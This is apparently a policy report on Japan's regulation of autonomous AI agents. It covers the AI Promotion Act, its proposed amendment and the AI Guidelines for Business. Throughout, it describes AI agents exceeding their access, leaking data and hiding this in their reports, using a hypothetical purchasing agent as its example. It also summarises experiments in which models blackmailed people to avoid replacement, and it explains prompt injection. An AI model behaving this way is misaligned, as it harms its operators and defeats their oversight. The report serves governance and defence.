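# How Japan's regulators and companies handle the risks of autonomous AI agents

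## AI agents, insider-style misbehaviour and Japan's use of non-binding rules

An AI agent is an AI system that senses its surroundings and acts on its own to reach a set goal, for instance by using software tools, files and accounts. Companies have started giving agents work that staff used to do, from customer support to purchasing. Japan regulates agents lightly. Its AI law promotes the technology and carries no penalties, its ministries publish non-binding guidelines, and its AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) writes technical guides that it cannot enforce.

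A hard case for that approach is an agent that misuses access its owner deliberately gave it. The agent may leak data, exceed its authority, deceive its user or hide what it did. In this report, "insider-style misbehaviour" means any such misuse, because the agent is like an employee who has a key to the building and doesn't need to break in.

### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to produce more text. It takes a question, writes an answer and stops. An agent runs on the same kind of model but works in a loop, which J-AISI splits into perceiving, deciding and acting. J-AISI revised its evaluation guide, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), in July 2026 to cover agents.

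A chatbot works from little more than what the user typed, while an agent chooses what information it needs for its goal and gets it by querying databases, opening files and calling outside services. An agent can also revise its interim conclusions, whereas a chatbot usually reasons once from question to answer and leaves early mistakes in place. The biggest difference is that an agent acts. It sends the email or updates the database itself, reads the response, and tries another approach if the first one failed, whereas a chatbot produces text or images that change nothing until a person uses them.

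Suppose a buyer types "find us a cheaper source of steel bolts". A chatbot replies with advice on negotiating, while an agent opens last year's orders, writes to four suppliers, reads the replies, asks two of them for a better price and fills in the order form. The buyer may not see any of these steps until the end.

Memory lets the agent keep this up over weeks, but it also becomes outdated. In *AIエージェントの実用化に向けた論点の整理*, an overview of open questions about agents for the Japanese foundation JIPDEC, Matsushita points out that an agent relying on what it learned about a user long ago may act against what that user wants today.

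This matters mainly because agents are given permissions. To buy bolts, the agent needs access to a mail account, some files and the ordering system, and whoever sets it up grants that access before anyone knows exactly how the agent will use it. Matsushita describes the change as a move from AI that people use to AI that people delegate to, and compares it with the principal-agent problem in economics. An employer cannot watch an employee all day and mostly learns the outcome. A human employee can at least explain a decision afterwards, which an AI agent cannot always do.

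The definition at the top follows the one that Japan's communications ministry (MIC) and economy ministry (METI) added to their joint AI Guidelines for Business in March 2026. It covers a wide range of systems, and J-AISI sorts them into levels by how much they do without a person's approval.

### Three causes of harm

An agent can do damage for roughly three reasons: it made an error, an outsider hijacked it, or it acted against its user's intentions with no outsider involved. J-AISI's guide lists risks of all three kinds, though under different headings.

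Errors are the most ordinary of the three, but an agent's loop compounds them. An agent that mistakes a price per hundred bolts for a price per bolt carries the wrong figure into the next step, concludes that the current supplier is far too expensive, and may cancel the contract. J-AISI calls this the amplification of errors and treats it as an old problem of language models that gets worse in agents.

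Hijacking mostly means prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI reads, so that it follows the attacker instead of its user. The attack works because a language model receives everything as text, including its user's request and a supplier's email, and has no fully reliable way to treat the request as an instruction and the email only as information. An agent reads far more outside material than a chatbot does, so an attacker has more places to hide instructions. If those instructions get into the agent's memory, they can keep distorting its decisions after the original email is gone.

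The remaining cause is misalignment, in which the agent pursues goals that do not match what its user wants. J-AISI traces this to badly specified goals or skewed training data. The possible results it lists include agents that override their permission settings, pose as a user with more authority, or give deliberately false answers. It also lists reward hacking, where a system scores well on a measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to represent. Because this definition is based on the user's intentions, people can recognise that an agent did something its user would have forbidden without deciding whether the agent has intentions of its own.

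The three are not always easy to tell apart. J-AISI notes that an agent can drift from its goal because of outside interference or a poorly written prompt, and that hostile behaviour can come from an attacker or from the agent's own reasoning. A company that discovers a confidential file has leaked may not know for some time which of the three occurred.

A company has to find out whether an agent's misbehaviour came from error, hijacking or misalignment, because the remedies differ. Better testing and a second check catch many errors. To guard against hijacking, a company has to limit the actions that text from outsiders can trigger. Misalignment is in the model itself, which most companies did not build and cannot retrain, so they can only contain it from outside. In all three cases, it helps to give an agent only the data, tools and permissions its task requires, which security specialists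 call least privilege. This does not make the agent more reliable, but it limits the damage the agent can do.

### The purchasing agent

A hypothetical case makes it easier to compare rules. A manufacturer runs a purchasing agent that can use the company's email, files and ordering system. Management tells the agent to cut spending on parts by the end of the quarter. Nobody reads the agent's emails before it sends them.

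The agent falls behind the target. In a file it is allowed to read, it finds a purchasing manager's login that nobody meant it to use. It uses the login to open a confidential list of the prices the company pays all its suppliers. It sends the list to one supplier and asks for a better offer. The supplier, who now knows what prices to beat, slightly undercuts the others. The agent places the order and reports to management that it has met the target. The report gives the new price and the saving but does not mention the login or the price list.

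The agent started with access that the company had given it, then exceeded its authority, leaked data and hid what it had done. These actions cover most forms of insider-style misbehaviour.

These steps could all have been errors. The agent may not have been told that the list was confidential, and the report may have left things out simply because it was a summary. Error is a somewhat plausible explanation for the leak alone, but a weaker one for the whole sequence, because each step served the target and went against what management would have said if asked. Either way, the company's list has been leaked, and the one document that should have revealed the leak does not mention it.

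In a variant of this case, the agent sends the same price list to the same supplier because an email from the supplier contains a planted instruction to do so. The company is now the victim of an attacker using prompt injection. A rule that deals well with the variant may do little about the original case, and vice versa.

MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) has a term for each of the three businesses in the example. The AI developer built the underlying model, the AI provider turned it into a purchasing service, and the AI business user is the manufacturer that uses the service in its business.

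### What the comparison with insiders rests on

Most corporate security is designed to keep outsiders out. It is much less able to detect misuse by someone who has a valid login and whose actions look like normal work. Companies have long had this problem with staff. The case for treating AI agents as the same kind of risk rests partly on experiments and partly on what AI companies have reported about their own models.

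In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the best-known experiments, placing sixteen models from several developers in fictional firms. Each model could read and send company email and had a harmless business goal. In the tests, the firm either planned to replace the model or adopted a strategy that conflicted with the model's goal. In one scenario the emails also revealed that the executive behind the replacement was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, models passed confidential documents to a competitor. Explicit instructions not to do such things lowered the rates but did not bring them to zero, which suggests that instructions are inadequate as a company's main safeguard.

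Anthropic called the behaviour agentic misalignment and compared it to a trusted colleague who begins to work against the company. It attributed the behaviour to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion, and said it knew of no such case in real use. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints Anthropic's text as study material.

The researchers designed the scenarios to corner the models and left them few other ways to reach the goal, so the percentages do not estimate how often an agent in an ordinary office would blackmail anyone. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed far more often in runs where it stated that the scenario was real (55.1%) than in those where it stated that it was a test (6.5%). All these models are now old. The experiments do establish that the behaviour can occur without any attacker. They also show that it was not specific to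 one company's training, since models from every developer tested showed some of it.

Evidence from closer to ordinary use came at the end of September 2026, when OpenAI dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. It did so because of safety concerns from internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that CNA relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). In *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), IANS quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model fell short on staying within the scope and authorisation of its task and on how it reported its work to the user. It did worse than its predecessor on both counts, Kanchwala reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

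These failings closely resemble the purchasing agent's use of a borrowed login and its incomplete report. OpenAI had meant to release this model to its customers within weeks, which makes the evidence stronger than Anthropic's in one respect. It is also weaker, because the press reports give no failure rates, and an outsider cannot tell how often the model overstepped or how serious the cases were. The comparison with the model's predecessor is still evidence against the assumption that each new model will behave better than the last.

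The same IANS report mentions a separate disclosure by OpenAI that its own agents had accessed government websites in the United States and Australia in unintended ways. The reports don't connect these cases with GPT-6.1 Astra, and "unintended" could cover a plain error. Still, agents have now gone beyond what their operator wanted at a real company, as well as in fictional ones.

OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release, but *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that no evaluation before deployment can detect what it calls an "agentic insider threat". It defines this as an agent that acts against human intent because of goals it picked up in training, with no outside adversary. The survey's closest human parallel is an employee who has sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals. Such a person passes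 every check and does good work until an unusual situation reveals the difference.

That conclusion is true mainly by definition, since an agent that fails the tests is excluded from the category. Some misaligned behaviour does turn up in testing, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But passing seems to be weak evidence of how an agent will behave in situations the tests did not cover, so someone has to keep monitoring it after it starts work.

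Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, drew a similar lesson in October 2026. He advised companies to treat every advanced model as an insider risk, whether or not its developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the model), as Constantin reported in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (2026). He reasoned that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised by an attacker, and did not argue that models are malicious. His comparison to an insider therefore covers error and hijacking as well as misalignment, while Anthropic and the survey use it for misalignment alone. The broader version is probably more useful to a company that wants to limit damage, because the company can act without first diagnosing the cause.

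In Nadella's view, companies already know to verify the identity of powerful insiders, limit their privileges, log their activity and contain them. He wants companies to keep authority over a model separate from supplying it. The company using a model should therefore set the controls on what the model can access, and keep them outside the model, because it remains responsible whatever the developer assures it.

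Constantin lists seven principles, several of which apply directly to the purchasing agent. Every meaningful action should leave a human-readable record that nobody can alter, and audits should not depend on the model under review. With both in place, the manufacturer would not have had to rely on the agent's own report to learn about the price list. An authorised person should also be able to stop a model mid-task, and a company should tell those affected when something goes wrong. The remaining principles are that a company should test whole systems continuously, decide for itself what a model may access, and never rely on a single model for an important outcome or let a model check its own work. Microsoft sells software for managing agents, so the advice suits its business, but it is also fairly standard security practice.

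### Soft law and agile governance

Nothing in Nadella's list is law, and neither is most of Japan's official advice on agents. That advice is soft law, which sets expectations but creates no legally enforceable duty. Ignoring it is not illegal in itself, but a company that does so may still break a binding law. If the leaked price list contained personal data, for example, Japan's privacy act would apply whatever the guidelines recommend.

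In their outline of the guidelines, MIC and METI list support for voluntary efforts among the basic concepts and ask businesses to use the text as one reference among others. They want precautions to be in proportion to the risk, measured by the size and probability of a possible harm, and they accept that a company's resources limit what it can do. They drew up the text with outsiders, including companies, researchers and consumer groups, and consulted around a hundred experts.

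The theory behind this is agile governance, in which a company's management repeats a cycle instead of complying once with fixed rules. Management analyses the company's risks and surroundings, sets goals, designs a system of controls, operates it, evaluates the results and starts again when something has changed. The ministries apply the same idea to their own text, which they call a "Living Document". They released version 1.0 in April 2024, version 1.1 in March 2025 and version 1.2 in March 2026. J-AISI has likewise revised its evaluation guide twice, in March 2025 and July 2026.

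The main argument for non-binding rules is speed, and it is a good one for agents, since a statute written in 2023 would have been designed for chatbots. Matsushita adds the deeper argument that the risks of agents may be hard to identify beforehand. Most AI rules worldwide, including the European Union's AI Act, sort systems by risk and so assume that this can be done. But agents act in situations their designers never considered, the same agent can be harmless in one company and dangerous in another, and chains of agents produce results that no one can predict from the individual agents. If the risks can't be identified beforehand, much depends on when and how people intervene while the agent is running, and Matsushita finds no settled method for choosing when to do so.

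The purchasing agent example shows a weakness in the agile governance cycle, because a company can evaluate only what it knows about. If the manufacturer judges the agent by the agent's own report, the quarter looks like a success, and the manufacturer may well give the agent more freedom when it next sets goals. Agile governance needs a source of information that the agent does not control, which soft law can recommend but not require.

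Developers have also disclosed little voluntarily so far. Matsushita cites an index of 30 leading agent systems compiled by researchers from MIT, Stanford, Cambridge and elsewhere. Only four of the developers' disclosures included safety evaluations specific to the agent. The researchers found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 systems and no information on third-party testing for 23. The index covers the world market, so it provides little information about Japanese firms in particular, but a Japanese manufacturer choosing a purchasing agent would have largely the same options.

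Six public bodies matter most for agents in Japan:

- The Cabinet Office coordinates national AI policy, including the government's AI Basic Plan.
- MIC is responsible for communications policy and co-writes the AI Guidelines for Business.
- METI is responsible for industrial policy and is the guidelines' other author.
- The Digital Agency runs shared government IT, including Gennai, a generative AI platform for about 180,000 government staff.
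- The Financial Services Agency supervises banks, insurers and securities firms, and with them their use of AI.
- J-AISI writes guides for evaluating AI systems and cannot enforce them.

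## The AI Promotion Act and the AI Basic Plan

The legal basis of Japan's AI policy is the AI Promotion Act (2025), a short statute that the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed on 28 May 2025. Most of the Act took effect on 4 June. The chapters on a basic plan and a strategy headquarters followed on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026), a set of slides on the state of AI policy. The Act has no penalties, but an amending bill that the government outlined in November 2026 may add them for the most capable models.

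### What the Act requires

The Act is meant to improve citizens' lives and develop the economy by promoting AI research and use. Article 2 defines AI by its function, as technology that artificially replaces human cognition, inference and judgement. AI agents fit that definition, although the Act never mentions them.

Under the principles in Article 3, Japan is to keep its own ability to develop AI, make its AI industries more competitive and take a leading role in international cooperation. Only one of the article's five paragraphs is about harm. It links crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement to AI used "for wrong purposes or in inappropriate methods", and calls for transparency and other necessary measures. This wording fits a person who misuses AI better than an agent that misuses its access while its owner pursues an ordinary business goal.

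The Prime Minister chairs the AI Strategy Headquarters, the Chief Cabinet Secretary and the minister for AI strategy are its deputies, and every other minister is a member. The Headquarters drafts the basic plan and coordinates policy. It can request documents and explanations from ministries and local governments, and may ask anyone else for cooperation if it finds this particularly necessary.

One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本の AI 法制* (2026) points out that only Article 7 of the Act's 28 articles is really addressed to companies. It covers anyone who develops AI products, provides them or uses AI in business, including the developer, the provider and the manufacturer in the purchasing-agent example. They are to "endeavor" to become more efficient and create new industries through active use of AI, and they "must cooperate" with government measures. The Act sets no consequence for refusing, and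 it does not require a company to test an agent, limit its access, keep records or report an accident.

Article 13 of the AI Promotion Act requires the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms. On 19 December 2025, the headquarters adopted a guideline, separate from the AI Guidelines for Business, that lists ten elements of proper AI use, such as safety, transparency and accountability, and encourages voluntary efforts. Under Article 16, the government gathers information on AI trends and analyses cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use of AI has infringed citizens' rights and interests. It then gives businesses guidance, advice and information, or takes "other necessary measures".

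A company that ignores all of this faces no fine, loss of licence or binding order under the Act. The government evidently doesn't read "other necessary measures" as a power to give orders, since it now wants the Diet to create one. One Asia Lawyers still warns companies not to conclude that they have nothing to do, because the guidelines set the standards of conduct that the Act leaves out. Criminal law and industry-specific statutes also still apply.

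The upper house's Cabinet Committee came closer to addressing the problem of misaligned agents in *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議*, a resolution it attached to the bill. It asked the government to promote research on AI alignment, which it described as making AI operate in line with human ethics, values and purposes. This request places no duty on companies. The committee also asked the government to weigh the benefits of adopting AI as well as minimise the risks.

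### Two basic plans in seven months

Article 18 of the AI Promotion Act requires the government to adopt an AI Basic Plan, which sets out the government's measures and puts no duties on companies. The cabinet approved the first plan on 23 December 2025 and a revised one on 14 July 2026.

Agents are central to the revised plan. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, AI has developed from a tool that supports work into one that makes and carries out decisions. The Cabinet Office also says that organisations are starting to run whole operations through agents, and that a country's economic, defence and technological strength depends on how it deploys them. The plan therefore calls for active use of agents, starting with the government.

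Between December and July, the aim for the government's own use of AI changed from getting officials used to generative AI in their everyday work to rebuilding the government's work and organisation around AI. The Digital Agency quotes the two versions together in *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026).

In the first plan, the government already promised to combine innovation with responses to risk. In the revision, it added that risks are becoming more complex and serious as agents and other technologies advance. It wants to respond with technical measures and better management inside organisations as well as law. People are to remain responsible for decisions, and the government is to examine how responsibility should be divided between people and AI. The summary contains no standard for what an agent may access or when a person must approve its actions.

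The government's main concern about advanced models was cyberattacks. In the June draft of the revision, it stressed the growing risk of attacks that exploit AI, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to a Jiji Press report relayed in Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. It proposed closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers in response.

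In the first plan, the government promised to roughly double J-AISI's staff, using Britain's AI Security Institute as the benchmark. The summary of the revised plan mentions stronger functions for J-AISI but gives no staffing figure, and in July 2026 the Cabinet Office still described the doubling as planned. More staff would let J-AISI evaluate more models, but the institute would still depend on developers' willingness to cooperate.

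On 19 December 2025, four days before the cabinet approved the first AI Basic Plan, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked for a fuller one by the following summer, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026). She wanted a roadmap for public and private investment, with investment targets, regulatory reform, training and a data strategy. Her request explains the timing of the early revision. The press attributed the revision to rapid advances in AI, which do explain much of the new content. The government now intends to revise the plan every year for the time being.

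This speed left little time for public comment. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, complained in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026) that the public had less than a week to comment on the draft, and asked for about a month. It had made a similar complaint about the Article 13 guideline. A system that relies on companies' voluntary cooperation probably needs to give them more time to comment.

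The July plan's most important commitment is to keep the government's rules, including the AI Promotion Act itself, under "active and constant" review. By the end of the year, the government was loosening many old rules and drafting a few new ones as part of that review.

### The review of more than 16,000 laws and rules

*Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (Ziegler, 2026) reported on 5 December that the government intends to review more than 16,000 laws, regulations and rules to clear legal obstacles to AI use. Not all of them will necessarily change.

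Related work had begun in October, when a council of ministers and experts met to draw up principles for reform by the end of the year. Jeong (2026), citing the Yomiuri newspaper, reported in *日, 변호사·세무사 업무 AI 도입 규제 완화 제도 정비 추진* that the government wants to let AI do some work now reserved for licensed professionals such as lawyers and tax accountants. An expert panel took up the same subject on 24 November, along with the question of who is responsible for a contract an AI agent makes, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (2026). The Regulatory Reform Promotion Council, which advises the government on deregulation, aims to finish its recommendations later, around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*.

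Some of these old rules obstruct AI agents but also provide human oversight. A rule that reserves a task for a licensed person makes an agent wait for that person's approval. If the government removes the rule without replacing it, it also removes that approval step.

In June, seven members of the council made a related point in *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* (Ochiai, Nakamuro, Ashizawa and colleagues, 2026). They argued for "modernising" rules instead of simply relaxing them, which includes adding or tightening rules where the risk calls for it. They also want fewer detailed specifications and more rules about performance and results. Under such a rule, a company could choose between a human approval step and some other safeguard, as long as the outcome was acceptable. This approach would suit a fast-changing technology, but it assumes that someone can measure how well an agent performs,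 which is difficult if the agent hides what it did.

### From investigations to a draft amendment

The government has used its Article 16 powers to investigate companies, and some of them did not cooperate. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026) reported that a Cabinet Office working group disclosed this on 18 November 2026 in its outline for changing the Act. The working group did not name those companies or say what the investigations were about. Under the present Act, companies face no legal penalty for refusing to cooperate.

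Members of the group, chaired by Professor Shishido of the University of Tokyo, had already raised doubts about Article 16 at their first meeting on 28 October. The minutes do not name the speakers. One member said that voluntary information-gathering works in some places but not in others, and that it may be time to make some disclosure compulsory. Another pointed out that the article assumes an infringement has already happened, so it is unclear whether the government can ask for a report when harm is only likely, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026).

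On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill based on this work. The government wants to finalise it early and submit it to the Diet, Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026) reported from Jiji Press. The changes under discussion are substantial:

| | The Act now | The proposed amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | No duty | Duty for providers of highly capable AI |
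| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Duty to report to the government |
| Government requests for information | Companies can refuse without penalty | Penalty for refusing |
| Government intervention | Guidance and advice | Recommendations and binding orders |
| Penalties | None | For breaking reporting duties or disobeying orders |

The working group described these penalties as indirect. A provider that neglects safety would be punishable only for then failing to report or to obey the government, not for the neglect itself. This is milder than what the Yomiuri described in October, when the government was also considering fines for companies that neglected to prevent cyberattacks. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) put the maximum penalties at 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses and a year in prison for individuals. These figures are tentative, since neither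 the outline of 18 November nor the Jiji report on the bill gives any amounts.

The bill would cover few companies, because the working group wants to regulate only AI that is capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm and that people in Japan use to some extent. This would include foreign services. The group has not yet decided how to measure capability. EU and Californian law use the amount of computation, but one member warned that the amount needed to reach a given capability will fall over time, and said the law should therefore also use tests of what a model can do.

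These harms are the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and serious disruption to society caused by AI that behaves unexpectedly. The last is the most relevant to misaligned agents. IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), relaying a Kyodo report, also lists AI that gets out of control among the threats the amendment is meant to address.

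### Does Japan need a binding AI law?

Officially, Japan needed a promotion law because it was behind in developing and using AI and many of its citizens were worried about it. In a government survey for 2024, 26.7% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 68.8% in the United States and 81.2% in China. The panel whose interim report preceded the Act, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, heard from 15 researchers, companies and others and recommended a suitable combination of existing laws and guidelines. On this view, existing laws already prohibit most harms from AI, and new duties would mainly discourage its use.

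The gap in adoption is weak evidence that strict law holds countries back. Germany, which is subject to the EU's much stricter AI Act, stood at 59.2% in the same survey, though most of that law did not yet apply in 2024. Use in Japan has since grown quickly. By Microsoft's figures for early 2026, the country ranked third in the world for growth. In its slides, the Cabinet Office links this growth to better Japanese-language models, not to the Act.

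At the working group's hearing on 11 November, Google advised against a "rigid approach" to the most advanced models and opposed any duties that apply before a company releases a model. Google said that if Japan wants incident reports, it should limit them to cases such as those that have actually caused serious damage in Japan, and align them with existing reports on cyber incidents.

Anthropic's Japanese arm took the opposite position at the same hearing. It called voluntary efforts by developers "insufficient" and supported clear rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models, including compulsory reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. Its position deserves some weight because the company is asking to be regulated. It also asked that one evaluation and one report be accepted in every country, which would keep its costs down.

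A working group member raised probably the best objection to relying on existing law. Industry-specific laws regulate AI close to the point of use, so they leave a gap at the stage where companies develop and experiment with models, which is where misalignment originates. A law on banking or medicine can punish a bank or hospital for what an agent did, but it does not require the developer to look for the problem beforehand.

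Google and Anthropic disagree mainly about timing. Google would have the government informed of a problem once it has caused serious damage, while Anthropic would have developers report on risks regularly. For insider-style misbehaviour, regular reports seem more useful, because an agent that conceals its actions also delays the discovery of any damage. However, these reports contain only what the developer has found and chosen to include.

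The working group's outline is a compromise between the two. It would make safety measures compulsory for powerful models, but it rules out regulating AI development and use as such, or covering all AI risks in one law. Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, told the group's first meeting that a simple choice between stricter and looser regulation no longer fits the problem. In practice, the outline would impose binding rules on perhaps a handful of developers and leave nearly everyone who deploys an agent under soft law.

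### The purchasing agent under the Act

The AI Promotion Act would do almost nothing about the purchasing agent. Before the leak, the manufacturer is already using AI actively, as Article 7 encourages. The Act does not require it to keep the manager's login out of the agent's reach, have someone approve the agent's emails or keep a record that the agent cannot alter.

The manufacturer has no duty to tell the government about the leak, so the government may never hear of it. Even if it does, Article 16 fits the case poorly. The manufacturer's purpose was legitimate, and the article is about infringements of citizens' rights and interests, while the leak mainly hurt the manufacturer and the suppliers who lost the order. The government could still study the case as part of its general research and advise all three companies. If the developer declined to explain why its model had used the login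 and left it out of the report, the government could not compel an answer.

The result is the same in the variant where the supplier plants an instruction in an email. The supplier is clearly using AI for a wrongful purpose, but the Act has no penalty for that, so any penalty would have to come from another law.

The proposed amendment would apply to at most one of the three companies, the developer. If its model were capable enough, the developer might have to take safety measures, and these might show that the model tends to exceed its authority before a manufacturer used it. The working group is reluctant to put the same duties on a provider that builds someone else's model into its service, and it would leave business users to existing law and guidelines. Even the developer would probably not have to report a leaked list of parts prices, because such a leak is far from a serious disruption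 to society.

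## The AI Guidelines for Business and their 2027 revision

The AI Guidelines for Business are the broadest of the guidelines that the AI Promotion Act relies on, and they cover all three companies in the purchasing-agent example. In March 2026, MIC and METI added their first substantial advice on AI agents. By October, officials had decided the advice was too basic and started rewriting it for a version they plan to publish in March 2027.

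### How the guidelines are built

The two ministries made the guidelines by merging three earlier sets, on AI research, AI use and company governance. They have revised the text about once a year since April 2024, and the current version is 1.2. Each ministry's expert panel discusses the drafts, and MIC, METI and J-AISI jointly run the secretariat. The consulting firm PwC works for both ministries as a contractor, according to MIC's *令和７年度の活動について* (2026).

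MIC and METI use the main part of the guidelines to explain why companies should take care with AI and what they should do, and the appendix to explain how to do it, with examples, checklists and notes on contracts. Most of the practical advice on agents is in the appendix, which was already more than 150 pages long in version 1.1.

The three values in the "why" are human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. The "what" consists of ten principles. In MIC and METI's outline, each business is responsible for seven of them: human-centric AI, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. Businesses should pursue the other three (education, fair competition and innovation) together with the rest of society.

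These principles are very general. Under safety, a company should prevent damage from uses outside the intended purpose, as far as it can control them. Under security, it should take "reasonable measures based on the technological level at the time". Neither principle is specific enough to determine which folders a company's agent should be able to read.

The ministries then add points for each of the three roles, so a company first has to work out which role or roles it has. A provider that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further) also counts as a developer, as Minoda explains in the Oh-Ebashi Newsletter (2026), a Japanese law firm's bulletin. Version 1.2 also clarifies who is responsible for alignment. The developer fine-tunes the model to follow human intentions, and the provider designs safe prompts and sets guardrails that block certain inputs or actions, while the manufacturer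 has none of these tasks.

Companies face no penalty for ignoring the guidelines, but the guidelines may matter in court. Two experts discussed this on 12 March 2026 at a joint meeting of MIC's panel and its parent council, recorded in MIC's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第32回) AIガバナンス検討会(第30回) 合同会議 議事概要* (2026). Hirano, who chairs the panel, argued that the AI Promotion Act had given the guidelines more weight, because under the Act businesses "must cooperate" with government measures. Kozuka, a panel member, said that negligence depends on the steps a developer took, and that the guidelines could come to define the steps society expects. Both help to shape the guidelines, so they have reason to want them to carry legal weight. Hirano acknowledged that there is little case law so far.

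### What version 1.2 added on agents

Version 1.1 did not define an AI agent. The only benefit of agents it mentioned was higher productivity, and it left their risks to a footnote, according to *AI事業者ガイドライン更新に向けた論点* (2025), a discussion paper by the secretariat of MIC's panel. Many panel members asked for more coverage of agents. One warned that agents sometimes buy or book things without their user's knowledge.

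The definition the ministries added in version 1.2 does not specify how much autonomy an agent must have. Fujimoto, an MIC official, told the panel in December 2025 that for now people set an agent's goal and the agent chooses only the means. He said this could change once several agents work together, because one AI might alter another's goal. His remarks are in MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第28回）議事概要* (2025). The case of the purchasing agent, whose goal was harmless, shows that autonomy over means alone can cause trouble.

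MIC and METI list the risks they added in *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), a set of slides they presented on 12 March. The first is that an agent acting on its own does something people did not intend. Agents are also more exposed to attack, because they connect to many outside systems and can be attacked in ordinary language, as in prompt injection. Their complex internal structure may make them harder to control. An agent that connects to outside systems may improperly send out internal data, including the contents of any database it can reach. Lastly, agents make it easier to write malicious code.

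Sakuma, another panel member, had given a real example of these new routes of attack in December. EchoLeak, a vulnerability researchers reported in June 2025, let an AI pick up malicious instructions from an email without anyone clicking a link. Sakuma concluded that companies need to control which databases an agent can reach.

The slides divide the new advice among the three roles:

- AI developers should limit the data that an agent handles to what is necessary, so that less can leak. They should also check that a model is authentic, because someone may have altered it maliciously.
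- AI providers should minimise data too, restrict the tools and systems that an agent connects to, and set suitable permissions to prevent unintended operations. They should also build a mechanism that brings human judgement into the process.
- AI business users should minimise data, check the agent's operation history regularly and report on it. Where an output could cause serious harm, they should use the mechanism for human judgement before going ahead.

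This is sensible advice, but the slides assign permission settings to the provider, while in practice the business user controls much of the access. The manufacturer decides which mailboxes and folders its purchasing agent can open, and the provider may not know what is in them. Data minimisation, which applies to all three roles, partly addresses this problem.

### Human approval is not mandatory

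Version 1.2 does not make human approval of an agent's actions mandatory, although some descriptions say it does. A company can let its agent send every email unchecked without breaking any rule in the guidelines. MIC and METI do call a mechanism for human judgement "important" for providers, and they call its use important for business users when serious harm is possible.

The mistaken belief that the guidelines require human approval may come from an earlier draft. The secretariat's December 2025 paper proposed making human approval mandatory for high-risk operations and assigned the measure to both providers and business users. The word "mandatory" does not appear in the ministries' slides from three months later. English summaries can also mislead readers who skim. Minoda writes that "attention must be paid" to mechanisms that incorporate human judgement, which describes at most a duty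 to consider them.

At the December meeting, Fujimoto said companies should build human judgement into important decisions, such as those that affect people's property or lives. But he cautioned that if a person has to approve too much, there is little point in using AI.

Hayashi, a panel member, doubted that human approval would mean much even where a company requires it. An agent that presents a detailed proposal has already narrowed the options and supplied the reasons, so the person approving it may only be confirming the agent's choice. This is a serious objection, and adding approval steps would probably make the problem worse, since someone who approves fifty requests a day is unlikely to study each one. This suggests that companies should use few approval steps and put them where a person can see information the agent did not select.

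Kozuka objected that the draft treated approval as a single measure for providers and business users, although it means completely different things for each. A provider has to make approval possible, including through the design of its contracts, while a business user has to decide who approves what. The ministries took up a similar distinction in October 2026.

### Why an agent's explanation proves little

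In version 1.2, MIC and METI warn developers that when a large language model gives grounds for a decision, it only produces reasons that sound plausible and does not explain its internal decision logic. This is one of the more useful additions because people auditing an agent's decisions need to understand why it made them, and the obvious method is to ask the agent.

An AI model chooses a supplier through a vast number of calculations. If someone then asks why, the model generates its answer as it does any other text, by producing words that fit the question and what came before. The answer may match the process behind the choice, but it is not guaranteed to. An agent could say it chose a supplier for its delivery record when it chose on price alone, even without any intention to mislead.

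For a company, the warning means that an agent's explanation is a poor substitute for records of what the agent did. A mail server's log, for example, shows that a message went to a supplier at 10:42 with a price list attached, even if the agent later gives a false account, by mistake or to deceive. The warning appears in the slides' advice for developers, although business users will read most of these explanations and be tempted to rely on them.

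On 10 February 2026, a member of METI's panel predicted that if nobody can explain an agent's output, companies will more often be unable to answer customers' questions about it, according to METI's *第八回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨* (2026).

### What the panels disagreed about

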